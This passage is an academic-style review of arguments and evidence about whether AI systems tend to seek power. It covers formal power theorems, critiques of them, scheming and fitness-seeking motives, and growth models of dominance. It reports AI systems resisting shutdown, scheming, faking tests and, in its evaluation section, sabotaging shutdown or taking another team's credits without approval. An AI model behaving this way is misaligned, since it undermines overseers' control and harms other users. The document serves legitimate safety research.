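Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), set out to measure power itself. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a *reward*, a number for how much the agent likes being there. Rewards that come later may count for less, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much of a reward's value survives each step of delay. An agent is *optimal* if no other way of choosing actions would give it a higher total. As Thorstad restates it, their measure of the power of a state s is:

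POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The average covers many possible reward functions, each weighted by its probability. The first factor turns a total over time into something like a reward per step. A state has high POWER if an agent starting there could do well at a wide range of goals.

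Suppose an agent can take one of two actions. The first leads to a single end state, where the agent stays permanently. The second leads to a junction, where it can choose any of three other end states. Each end state has an independent random reward, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The single end state has an average reward of 1/2, so its POWER is 0.5. At the junction, the agent can take the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4, so the junction's POWER is 0.75. Without discounting, the agent goes to the end state with the highest reward of the four, so it takes the second action three times in four.

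The three-in-four figure doesn't depend on rewards being evenly spread. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and the highest reward lands behind the second action in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if the futures behind action A include a relabelled copy of all the futures behind action B, then for any starting rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them favour A as favour B.

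Models of this kind usually treat shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, like the end state at the fork. So for most shufflings, an optimal agent avoids being switched off. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

Patience matters at the fork too. An impatient agent may pass up power that a patient one would take, because going through the junction takes an extra step. Suppose the junction has no reward of its own and each step of delay halves the value of a reward. The agent then chooses the single end state 62.5 per cent of the time, even though the junction still has the higher POWER. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires a copy of a future to match the original step by step.

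### Agents that settle for less than the best

Real systems are rarely optimal, so Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) turned to a weaker condition, Flint's *retargetability*, the property that lets someone reset a thermostat by turning its dial. Suppose the agent at the fork picks at random from all the end states whose reward is above some threshold. If two end states swap rewards, they also swap their chances of being chosen. Provided that at least one reward is above the threshold, the agent therefore ends up in each state equally often over all 24 ways of assigning the rewards. It still takes the second action three times in four, as would an agent that wanted the lowest reward it could get.

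An agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin takes each one half the time, whatever the rewards are. A system that copies what people do is also hard to redirect by changing a reward. Retargetable agents, by contrast, choose an outcome and then do whatever leads to it. If most outcomes can't be reached without power, these agents will usually seek power. Modest goals are therefore less reassuring than they sound, because an agent that would settle for any of a thousand good outcomes may still have to gain power to reach the one it picks.

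Turner and Tadepalli speculated that training works in a similar way, so different rewards would instil different internal goals, most of which would lead an agent to seek power. Thorstad objects that this goes well beyond what they proved, and only experiments can show whether real training produces power-seeking agents.

### Empowerment

An older measure of power leaves out goals altogether. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed *empowerment* in 2005, borrowing the mathematics that engineers use for telephone lines. They treated an agent's actions as a message and the state that follows as what arrives at the other end. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the agent can send into its own future in this way:

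empowerment = the highest possible value of I(actions; later state)

Here I stands for mutual information, which is how much information the actions give about the later state, in bits. Empowerment is the highest value of I across all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of states the agent can reach, which is 0 bits at the single end state and about 1.6 bits at the junction. Suppose the junction is faulty, so that every exit leads to a random one of the three end states. Three futures are still possible, but the agent has no influence over which one occurs. Its empowerment falls to 0 and its POWER to 0.5, the same as at the single end state.

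Additional options raise the two measures by different amounts. Each doubling of the number of end states adds one bit of empowerment. With rewards drawn as before, a junction with n end states has a POWER of n ÷ (n + 1), so going from three end states to six raises POWER from 0.75 to about 0.86, but going from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it only from 0.9990 to 0.9995. An agent that wants a good end state will soon have nearly all the options it can use, but the reward of an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible keeps growing with its resources. Most goals may therefore give some reason to gain power, but far fewer give a reason to keep gaining it without limit.

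### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow asks how much we can infer about an AI's choices if we know nothing about what it wants. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and works out what she would choose if she were perfectly rational.

Gallow first questions Bostrom's inference that an agent will pursue what would be useful to it. A billion pounds would help most people get what they want, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years of effort and usually fails. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to improve her mind would delay the delivery.

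Some people have answered that gaining power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes something about Sia's desires. He is right about drawbacks such as having to deceive people, which matters only to an agent that dislikes doing it. But the risk of failure depends largely on ability, so a more capable agent would usually face less of it.

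Gallow then proves that when Sia has only two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either one, even if one leads to vast resources and the other to none. This is because every set of desires that favours one option has an equally probable mirror image that favours the other. Gallow also allows Sia to care about what she does as well as what she gets. If she enjoys calculating the digits of π, she may prefer to keep calculating even if pausing to take over the world would let her calculate more digits later.

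With more options, or several decisions in a row, some biases do appear. Sia favours acts that leave less to chance. When an act has many possible results, the ones she likes and the ones she dislikes tend to cancel out, so its overall value is usually middling. An act with one sure result is more likely to be very good or very bad by her standards. If the value of a sure result has a standard deviation of 1, the value of a coin toss between two results has a standard deviation of about 0.71, and that of an even draw from four has 0.5. With three or more acts to choose from, the act whose value has the largest standard deviation is the most likely to be her favourite. The effect can be small. In Gallow's example, the chances that she chooses each of the three acts are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

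Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose new desires would make her choose prize A, while her current ones leave her free to choose A or B. Changing her desires then leads to one possible result, while keeping them lets her pick the better of two. If how much she likes each result is drawn at random from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

For much the same reason, she favours choices that lead to more choices. Suppose there are ten prizes, and each day she can take that day's prize or wait for the next. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so nine times in ten she waits.

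Gallow finds that Sia, an agent with random desires, has no general bias toward survival, improving her mind, or acquiring technology or resources. Her preference for having further choices can even put her life at risk. Suppose she can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Most of the plans open to her begin with a round of roulette, so she will usually play.

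This odd result comes from how Gallow draws Sia's desires. How much she likes being safe today is independent of how much she likes being safe after one round of roulette. Similarly, she might love a thousand paperclips from a rented factory and hate a thousand from a stolen one. An agent that cares only about paperclips would like both equally, but this kind of draw has no chance of producing such an agent. Gallow would answer that anyone who expects an AI not to care about its methods is already assuming something about its desires. That is a fair reply to people who claim to assume nothing. However, engineers often define an AI system's task by its results, which is some reason to expect its goals to depend less on methods than Sia's do.

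Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's suggestion that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. He also warns against confusing *more likely* with *likely*. For example, people asked to pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either.

### How much power an agent would seek

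Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are often all called instrumental convergence. The weakest is that power would help many agents reach their goals. The next is that many agents would pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. Thorstad notes that money would help him reach many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that the fear of an AI takeover depends on the strongest claim and that the theorems don't establish it.

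He thinks Turner and colleagues support, at most, the claim that an AI already bent on takeover would resist being switched off. Their definition of power also fits an agent that uses what it gains to save the whales. In a 2024 paper, Thorstad adds that many of these arguments assume an AI clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp why it shouldn't. Defenders can reply that an agent may understand a moral reason without caring about it. Thorstad accepts that this is possible but wants an argument that it is likely.

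One of his objections imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, which the agent can never leave once it enters. If 100 of these states replaced the single end state at the fork, the best of the 103 end states would be in Dreamland about 97 per cent of the time, so by the same counting argument most agents should choose to go there. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If they wouldn't, because they'd see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then we can't predict much about what an agent will choose from the number of states.

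The second answer is surely right, and it weakens the counting argument without refuting it. An agent that wants paperclips can use factories, energy and time, but it has no use for 100 ways of counting sheep. Counting options works when the options differ in ways that are likely to matter for the agent's goals. To know whether they do, we have to know something about those goals, and Turner and colleagues hoped to make the argument without that information.

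Thorstad also asks why it matters what most shufflings of an agent's values would favour, since an agent acts on the values it actually has. Suppose Thorstad can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most shufflings of his values would have him commit a crime, but he was never likely to end up with those values, and adding more crimes to his options wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

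Defenders can answer that AIs don't get the kind of upbringing Thorstad got from his parents. Shuffling represents a designer's ignorance, and it is a poor guide only if the designer has good control over which goals the system ends up with. Turner accepts that knowing a lot about a system's objective can be enough to rule out most of the power-seeking shufflings. Tarsney adds that the exact odds may not matter much for safety, because even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent AI seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how precisely training can select an AI's goals, which theorems about shuffled rewards cannot settle.

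### When options can't be ranked

Tarsney tries to defend the part of the thesis he thinks is right. His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. It maximises expected utility, meaning it picks the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by their probabilities. The agent's values are random, but Tarsney assumes much less about them than Gallow does. He assumes that each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, that no set of values is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes.

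In his account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of *lotteries*. A lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He compares two positions in four ways, and each comparison supports a prediction about which position an agent with random values would choose.

| What position A offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that B offers, and more | Chooses A more often than B |
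| Every lottery that B offers, with room to improve on each in every direction | Almost certainly chooses A |
| A relabelled copy of everything B offers, and more | Chooses A at least as often as B |
| A relabelled copy of everything B offers, with room to improve on each in every direction | Chooses A more often than B |

Tarsney partly answers Gallow by allowing an agent to reach the same outcome by different routes and value it equally each time. A living agent that does nothing gets roughly the same results as a dead one, so survival offers every lottery over outcomes that death does, and usually more. Information is also useful, since an agent that gets it for free can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway. Resources such as money or energy help with almost any goal and may improve an agent's options in every direction. If they do, nearly any agent would accept a small enough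 risk to get them.

But free gains are rare. Most choices open up some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank all of them and predict what a random agent will do. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have one of two kinds of power. A veto lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. A boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

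An agent that is easy to please might value three of the outcomes at 1 and the last at 0. The veto guarantees it a good outcome, so its expected utility is 1 with the veto and 5/6 with the boost. An agent that is hard to please might value only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Its expected utility is 1/3 with the veto and 1/2 with the boost. Which option gives more power depends on what the agent values, so we can't say in general which one a power-seeker would choose.

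The problem nearly disappears when an agent has a chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than this for any agent of Tarsney's kind, and being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is nearly as good. The thesis is therefore most predictive when a superhuman AI has a real chance of taking control of everything, and much less predictive in a complicated world where even the strongest agents have no such chance and seeking power is risky.

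This limits how much the theorems can support the case for dominance. That case starts from a mixed population in which no agent is close to absolute power, and it is meant to explain how one of them gets there. Tarsney's result is most useful near the end of that process. At the beginning, an agent may have many possible next steps that his comparisons can't rank.

### One agent choosing

Tarsney leaves open whether an agent that seeks power would also try to take it from others. If some friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza and no need to weaken the rest. But when people want different things and won't give way, one person can be sure of getting their choice only if nobody else can block it.

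This is the gap plex conceded between the theorems, which concern one agent's choices, and the convergence thesis, which concerns competition among several agents. The paperclip machine shows why the theorems' results don't automatically carry over to competition. After eight days of building, it has 256 machines and no paperclips. That was the best plan for a machine with no rivals, but if a rival seizes all 256 machines on the eighth night, a machine that made one paperclip a day has done better.

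## Whether training produces agents that plan far ahead

The paperclip machine was a planner by definition. Real AI systems get their habits from training, an automatic process that repeatedly adjusts a network's internal settings to improve its score on some task. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring but don't specify how the resulting system thinks. The case for dominance depends on training producing systems that choose actions for their long-term consequences. Developers might aim for this, or it might happen unintentionally.

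### Building planners on purpose

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, lists what an AI would need to seek power against its developers' wishes. It must be able to compare plans, and the plans must drive its behaviour. A language model that outlines a bank robbery for a novelist may be able to compare plans, but the outline doesn't determine what it does next. The AI must also follow a plan to the end, and some of the plans it considers must involve seeking power. Finally, it must care about some outcome in the world over a period long enough to gain power and use it. If it has ten minutes to finish a coding task, it may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would be useful.

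Carlsmith expects developers to create most of these conditions deliberately, because companies want AI systems that can run an experiment, finish a week-long coding project or manage a business. He is less sure about the long time horizon, because he sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI that cares about the unlimited future, and many useful tasks end fairly soon. But helping a company grow over five years requires a longer horizon. A long horizon could also arise by accident, if training an AI to be harmless left it wanting to minimise harm in the distant future.

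Carlsmith also thinks people could get a lot of useful work from systems that lack some of these properties. But somebody could still turn such a system into a planner, perhaps by having it imitate an ambitious strategist.

In the debate over Amodei's complaint about vague arguments, one defender of his position raised a more direct challenge by describing two ways an AI might write software. A consequentialist works out which actions would make the finished program most likely, and may notice that taking over the world would help. A system with *shaped cognition* has learned to do the things that produce good code. It might understand the argument for taking over the world, find no fault in it, and carry on programming. Human experts often work like this, recognising the right move where a novice has to reason it out. But habit alone is not enough for some projects, such as reaching the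 Moon.

Earlier in the same exchange, an opponent argued that a system with no tendency to seek power won't be powerful enough for the work people most want done, and that even if it were, someone else could easily build a stronger system that did seek power. The first claim restates the convergence thesis, so it isn't evidence for it. The second is about competition between developers. Even if it is true, careful developers might still get the kind of system they want, because the claim depends on what the least careful ones will do.

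### Convergent rationality

In 2019 the machine-learning researcher David Krueger gave the name *convergent rationality* to the idea that AI systems become more consequentialist as they become more capable, whatever their design. This is close to what plex later argued. Krueger believed the idea lay behind many disagreements about AI risk, but suspected its strong form was false.

Krueger's main example was a system that learns to sort data into categories. Suppose it labels photographs as cats or dogs, and some are too blurred for anyone to tell. It can't reach 100 per cent accuracy by making better predictions, but it could by replacing the test with photographs of cats and always answering "cat". A consequentialist aiming for accuracy would do this if it could. In his experience, systems trained in the usual way don't, even when they have the opportunity. If the strong thesis is right,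 they would start to do so given enough capacity and training pressure.

Readers of his analysis offered reasons to expect some movement in that direction. An agent that can design its own successor will tend to leave out its own defects. For example, an agent whose makers fixed in it the belief that 51 is prime would see no need to fix the same belief in its successor, because it would assume that any competent reasoner would reach it. The successor would then discover that 51 is 3 × 17. Other limits, such as a short time horizon, would survive, because an agent that cares only about the next hour has no reason to build a successor that cares about next year.

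Krueger compared repeated self-improvement to counting. Someone who keeps adding one never reaches infinity, and an agent that keeps improving itself may likewise never become a different kind of reasoner.

However, training can get around a system's limits even if the system never reflects on itself. OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot whose controller had no memory, and came to believe that the robot sometimes stored information in the position of its arms. Training might produce planning in a similar way. If a network has to solve enough hard and varied problems, the simplest solution may be an internal process that searches for good actions. Krueger thought this was broadly correct and counted it among three main technical reasons to worry about AI risk. But the argument gives more reason to expect planning than to expect planning far ahead, since a network that searches for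 good chess moves never has to look beyond the end of the game.

Krueger thought people's incentives to build goal-directed systems were a larger source of risk than any drift of this kind. One reader replied that even a 1 per cent chance that the thesis is true would have most of the same implications for safety plans. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make the thesis more likely.

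### The feedback gap

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of human writing. *Simulators vs Agents* (WillPetillo, 2025) describes the view that this produces a *simulator*, which can imitate people with goals without pursuing any goal itself. *Agents, Tools, and Simulators* illustrates the difference with chess. A model that simulates a grandmaster will make a mistake where the grandmaster probably would, whereas AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, plays to win from every position.

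Another post in the same series proposes that the *feedback gap* determines which kind of system training produces. The gap is the delay, uncertainty or amount of inference between an action and its feedback. In text prediction the gap is close to zero, because training immediately compares each guess with the real next word, and the guess doesn't affect the text that follows. In a game, a move may prove good or bad only forty moves later, so it helps to look ahead.

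A program that earns a reward for collecting coins on a grid can memorise a route if the coins are always in the same places. If the coins move around, it has to learn to head for them wherever they are, and if walls block the way, it has to find a path around them. If the reward also changes from one game to the next, the most useful habits to learn may be those that help with almost any reward, such as gaining power, or the program may find a way to tamper with the reward.

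The account is plausible, but it is presented as a set of intuitions. Testing it would require training otherwise identical systems with gaps of different lengths.

One of these authors raised this with plex in 2026. If the gap matters this much, the convergence thesis requires either that people are bound to train AI systems under wide gaps and that such training is bound to produce consequentialists, or that power-seeking patterns emerge and take over even where the gap is small. Otherwise, the thesis describes a risk that depends on people's choices. plex guessed that the gap affects how fast systems decay toward consequentialism, not whether they do. Even training by imitation would move that way over time, plex suggested, because text from one model becomes training data for the next, and some patterns are more likely than others to be passed on. plex expects similar selection between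 the circuits of a single network, between agents, and between organisations.

How fast power-seeking spreads could matter as much as whether it spreads, though. Suppose one pattern in a million is power-seeking, and the ratio of power-seeking patterns to others rises by 1 per cent with each generation of models. Power-seeking patterns would take nearly 1,400 generations to become as common as the rest. If the ratio rose by 50 per cent each time, they would take about 34. At three generations a year, the first case would take more than four centuries and the second about eleven years.

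Power-seeking could also become less likely with each generation if developers filter power-seeking text out of their training data. Within a single network, training strengthens whatever improves the score, so it would weaken a circuit that gained control over the others but made the score worse. Plex's claim therefore holds at this level only if power-seeking improves the score.

### Different motives with the same score

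Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the *behavioural selection model* to predict which motives training will produce. They define a *cognitive pattern* as a part of an AI's thinking that drives its behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that the patterns most likely to control an AI once it is in use are those whose actions during training did most to get those patterns selected.

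Suppose a developer trains a coding system by checking its programs against a few tests. A program can pass without solving the problem if it contains the answers those tests expect. Systems with quite different motives might all learn to write such programs.

| Motive | Why it does well in training | What it may do when people use the system |
|---|---|---|
| *Fitness-seeker* | It wants a high score, or wants to be the pattern that developers put to use | Look for new ways to get what it wants |
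| *Schemer* | It has some other long-term goal and needs to get through training to gain power for it | Disable oversight or try to take control from people |
| *Kludge* | It has a collection of habits that scored well, such as faking tests and flattering users | Repeat those habits, with little ability to pursue an unfamiliar plan |

The model supports part of plex's claim. Patterns that cause themselves to be selected tend to gain influence, but they don't have to want it. If all three motives lead to the same behaviour in training, the training score can't distinguish between them, so other factors determine which one a system ends up with.

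In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith estimated the chance of scheming. Many long-term goals would give an AI a reason to score well now and gain power later, which makes scheming look common. But for any particular model to scheme, several conditions must hold at once, including that its goals survive training and that scoring well is a good way to advance them. After weighing these considerations, he guessed that the chance was roughly 25 per cent for a model that has goals and understands its own situation. He also warned that counting possible goals can mislead, because training may select against scheming strongly enough to outweigh the number of goals that would lead to it. Thorstad raises a similar objection to the theorems on power.

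According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model learns to simulate characters, and later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, an AI would plan far ahead to gain power if its Assistant were the kind of character who does so. *Agents, Tools, and Simulators* gives reinforcement learning a larger role, and treats models trained this way as agents that use a simulator's output. The two views lead to different forecasts of an AI's goals. If training only refines a character, human writing will continue to shape those goals, but if it builds an agent on top of the simulator, the tasks and rewards will matter more as developers add more reinforcement learning.

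*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out some influences on an AI's motives. One is what the AI might conclude by reflecting on those motives, which could turn out to be the most important influence. Another is what AI systems may pick up from each other once people are using them, much as culture explains a great deal of human motivation that natural selection doesn't.

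### Wanting a good score

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that misbehaviour in current systems increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. These systems fake their way through tests, train on the questions they will later face, and play down problems in their own work. Some fitness-seekers would want a high reward for the current task, others would want each of their actions to be reinforced, and others would want to be the system that people use.

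Motives like these are less dangerous than a schemer's. People can often satisfy them with few resources. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares them to hunger, a drive that natural selection made strong but that now takes relatively little to satisfy. Fitness-seekers also have little reason to help each other, since an AI that wants only its own reward would report another copy of itself if it were rewarded for doing so. Because fitness-seekers want results now, they are likely to misbehave where developers can see it.

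Redwood Research doesn't expect fitness-seeking to remain harmless or stable. One copy of an AI might take up an ambitious goal because someone gave it an ambitious task, because it needs to cover up an earlier lie, or because it starts to wonder what seeking reward means once training has ended. It could then pass the goal on to other copies through shared notes or memory. An AI with a long-term goal has a reason to spread that goal, while an AI that wants a high reward for its present task doesn't, so the long-term goal may become dominant even if it starts out rare. This is a concrete version of plex's claim that power-seeking patterns spread, though it depends on AI systems sharing memory or learning from one another as they work.

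Developers might also favour agents that plan far ahead by accident. Training away the misbehaviour they notice favours systems that misbehave less visibly, including those willing to wait before misbehaving. A sufficiently capable fitness-seeker might also decide that controlling the people who set its reward is safer than relying on them, and so seek a great deal of power even though its goal is modest.

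### When power would be worth the trouble

An AI could have the planning ability and the long horizon and still not seek power. Carlsmith's last condition is that seeking power must be the better choice overall, given everything the AI cares about. He gives the example of an employee who could try to hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with an even chance of success. If she succeeded, she would have to live abroad under a false identity.

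Suppose she values her present life at 40, a life abroad with the money at 100, and failure at −50. Her dislike of lying and stealing takes 30 off the value of success, leaving 70. At even odds, the theft has an expected value of 10, so she stays in her job. She would steal only if her chance of success were above 75 per cent. If her dislike took off 70 instead, the theft would be worth at most 30, and she would refuse even if success were certain.

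Carlsmith thinks the traditional argument for AI takeover skips most of this calculation, because it imagines a superintelligence that could take over easily and in many ways. Such an AI would have little reason to fear failure, and if it objected to lying, it could probably take over without it. It would only need to prefer a world it controlled to the best alternative. For weaker systems, people can still change the outcome by making the honest option more attractive, or the dishonest one harder or more repugnant to the AI. Tarsney found the same pattern in his theorems, which are most predictive when absolute power is within reach.

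### Tests of current models

Researchers have started to measure how often language models behave in the ways that instrumental convergence predicts. One common test, InstrumentalEval, gives a model 76 written scenarios about behaviours such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people. A second model judges whether each response shows the behaviour.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, applied this test to 16 versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive points in its training. After the model had learned from example answers, 25.0 per cent of its responses showed instrumental behaviour. The rate was 38.2 per cent after the next stage, which trained it on people's or other models' preferences between answers. The developers then used reinforcement learning on problems with answers a computer can check,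 as in mathematics and coding. The rate rose to 46.1 per cent early in this stage but ended at 11.8. A larger model from the same family also finished lower, at 22.4 per cent, down from 35.5 before the preference stage.

More than half of the rise therefore came before reinforcement learning began. The peak is uncertain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the responses at that point, compared with 88 per cent at the end. Alparslan and colleagues cut off each response at 1,024 tokens, or short pieces of text, so if the later versions reasoned at greater length, the judge may have seen less of what they would have proposed. The fall fits the feedback-gap account, since gaining resources rarely helps solve a mathematics problem, but the study didn't vary the gap.

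A short instruction can have a much larger effect. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested the same scenarios with two different closing instructions. One encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act and keep control of resources, and the other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. The 30-billion-parameter Instruct version of Qwen3, an open model trained to follow instructions, showed instrumental behaviour in 81.7 per cent of responses with the first instruction and 2.8 per cent with the second. For the version without that training, the figures were 60.0 and 25.4 per cent.

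These results count against the idea that current models have a fixed drive for power that overrides instructions. They don't show what the models would do by default, because Hoscilowicz reports no results without either ending. Models this easy to restrain are also easy for someone else to push toward seeking power. A scheming model pretending to be obedient would give the same reassuring answers. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions, which might be harder to hide. For example, a model might judge the same replacement differently when it is the one being replaced.

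Another weakness of written scenarios is that a model may treat them as fiction. Unclear instructions can also distort the results. In one well-known set of experiments, models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, but later analysis traced much of this to ambiguity about what they were supposed to do.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid both problems by giving ten models ordinary office and computing work. In one of the seven tasks, a team's cloud-computing budget is running out. The model can request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval. The researchers ran each task in eight variants, three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software checked what the model had actually done.

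Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Blocking the permitted route raised the rate from 1.9 to 17.6 per cent. In Carlsmith's terms, this made the honest option worse, because the model could no longer complete the task honestly. Telling models that success was critical made no difference. In two variants where the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it in about 8 per cent of runs when it was useful and about 0.5 per cent when it wasn't.

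That last comparison is the best evidence here that usefulness itself affects what models do, but it doesn't show that they want power. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and found that in 83 the model was clearly using the shortcut to finish its task. In 74 of those, it had tried the permitted route first. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, with the permitted route blocked, shortcut use fell from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18 when the model had an approved way to report that it was stuck.

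All of these tasks were short, and none gave a model anything to gain from power it might use months later. A model that takes another team's credits to finish its current task might not seek resources for the long term.

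## When a lead in power grows and when it shrinks

Whether a lead in power grows depends on how an agent's gains increase with the power it already has. Even if every agent in a mixed population seeks power over the long term and puts all it has into gaining more, the strongest might not end up with nearly all of it. For example, if two savers start with different amounts and both reinvest a 5 per cent return every year, the ratio between their fortunes stays the same.

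Let x be an agent's power, and suppose it grows like this:

dx/dt = a·x^b

The left side is the gain per unit of time. The number a is the agent's efficiency at turning power into more power, and b sets how its gains scale with its size. If an agent doubles its power, its gains quadruple when b is 2, double when b is 1, and rise by about 41 per cent when b is 1/2. Dividing both sides by x gives the agent's proportional growth rate, which is what a saver would call the rate of return:

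growth rate = a·x^(b − 1)

Now let y be the power of a weaker agent with the same a and b. The ratio x/y grows at the leader's rate minus the follower's:

growth rate of x/y = a·(x^(b − 1) − y^(b − 1))

Because x is larger than y, the difference is positive if b is above 1, so the ratio rises. If b is exactly 1, the difference is zero and the ratio stays fixed. If b is below 1, the follower grows proportionally faster and the ratio falls toward 1. The table shows this for a leader that starts at 2 and a follower that starts at 1, with a = 1.

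| b | Power at time t, starting from x₀ | Leader and follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | x₀ ÷ (1 − x₀t) | 10 and 1.67 at time 0.4 | 6 |
| 1 | x₀ × e^t | 5.44 and 2.72 at time 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | (√x₀ + t/2)² | 41.1 and 36 at time 10 | 1.14 |

With b = 2, the formula gives the leader infinite power at time 0.5, so a real agent must hit some limit before then. With b = 1/2, the gap between the two agents grows from 1 unit to about 5, even though the ratio of their power falls. Dominance depends on shares of total power, so the ratio matters more than the gap.

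In all three cases the follower retraces the leader's path after a fixed delay, which is 0.5 units of time when b is 2, about 0.69 when b is 1 and about 0.83 when b is 1/2. Although the delay is fixed, the amount of growth during it changes. A seven-day head start makes the leader less than 1 per cent more powerful than the follower if power doubles every two years, but 128 times as powerful if it doubles every day.

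### When one agent is more efficient

"Pythia" claims that more intelligent agents compound their power faster, which means they have a higher a. With b = 1, that is enough for dominance. If two agents start with equal power and grow at continuous rates of 10 and 8 per cent a year, the faster one will have ten times the other's power after ln(10) ÷ 0.02, or about 115 years, and a hundred times after another 115. An existing lead doesn't stop a faster-growing agent from catching up when b is 1. If the faster agent started with a tenth of the other's power, it would draw level in about 115 years.

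With b = 1/2, even a permanent advantage in efficiency has a limited effect. If two agents start with equal power, one with a = 10 and the other with a = 8, the ratio of their power approaches (10 ÷ 8)², or about 1.56, so the more efficient agent never has more than 61 per cent of their combined power. With b = 2, a head start can outweigh lower efficiency, because the agent with the larger product of a and starting power reaches runaway growth first. An agent that starts at 2 with a = 0.8 will increase its lead over one that starts at 1 with a = 1.

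The claim that more capable agents will dominate therefore holds only if b is at least 1 or a stronger agent's efficiency keeps rising as it grows. An agent that spends part of its power on other values also has a lower a, and how far this sets it back again depends on b.

### Returns to self-improvement

The usual reason to expect a b above 1 is that an AI system could improve its own design and then use its greater ability to improve it again. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The growth of the reactor's output depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. With k at 1.0006, output doubled every two minutes. A small fraction of the neutrons came out late, and without that delay output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

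Yudkowsky sorted opinions about AI by the value of k they imply. If k is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one and progress gradually stops. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually. If k is far above 1 and each round of improvement is quick, one system might go from modest ability to superintelligence before anyone else catches up.

However, a reaction with a constant k above 1 grows only exponentially, so b is 1, and the ratio between the outputs of two identical reactors would stay the same. For the ratio between two AIs to grow, k has to rise as the leading AI improves, or its rounds of improvement have to get shorter. Yudkowsky thought both could happen, because people have produced all known technology with roughly the same brains, whereas an AI could use its gains to build a larger brain, faster processors and better algorithms.

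Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the same problem with a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power here means the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, not Yudkowsky's measure in bits. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose an AI supplies all the effort itself, so that doubling its ability doubles the effort. If recalcitrance stays constant, b is 1. If recalcitrance halves with each doubling of ability, b is 2, and if it rises by 41 per cent with each doubling, b is 1/2. The disagreement is therefore about whether improvements get easier or harder to find as ability grows, and how quickly.

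Chess gives evidence for both answers. A fixed chess program needs exponentially more computing power for a steady rise in its rating. But a later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated about 500 points higher than Deep Blue with about a fifth of the computing power, because people had found better algorithms. Yudkowsky's other main evidence is human evolution. Human brains look much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, and evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*. He inferred that better minds do not become drastically harder to design, at least up to the human level. Natural selection works very differently from an AI laboratory, though, and he warned against picking one historical curve and assuming that AI will follow it.

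### Estimates for AI research

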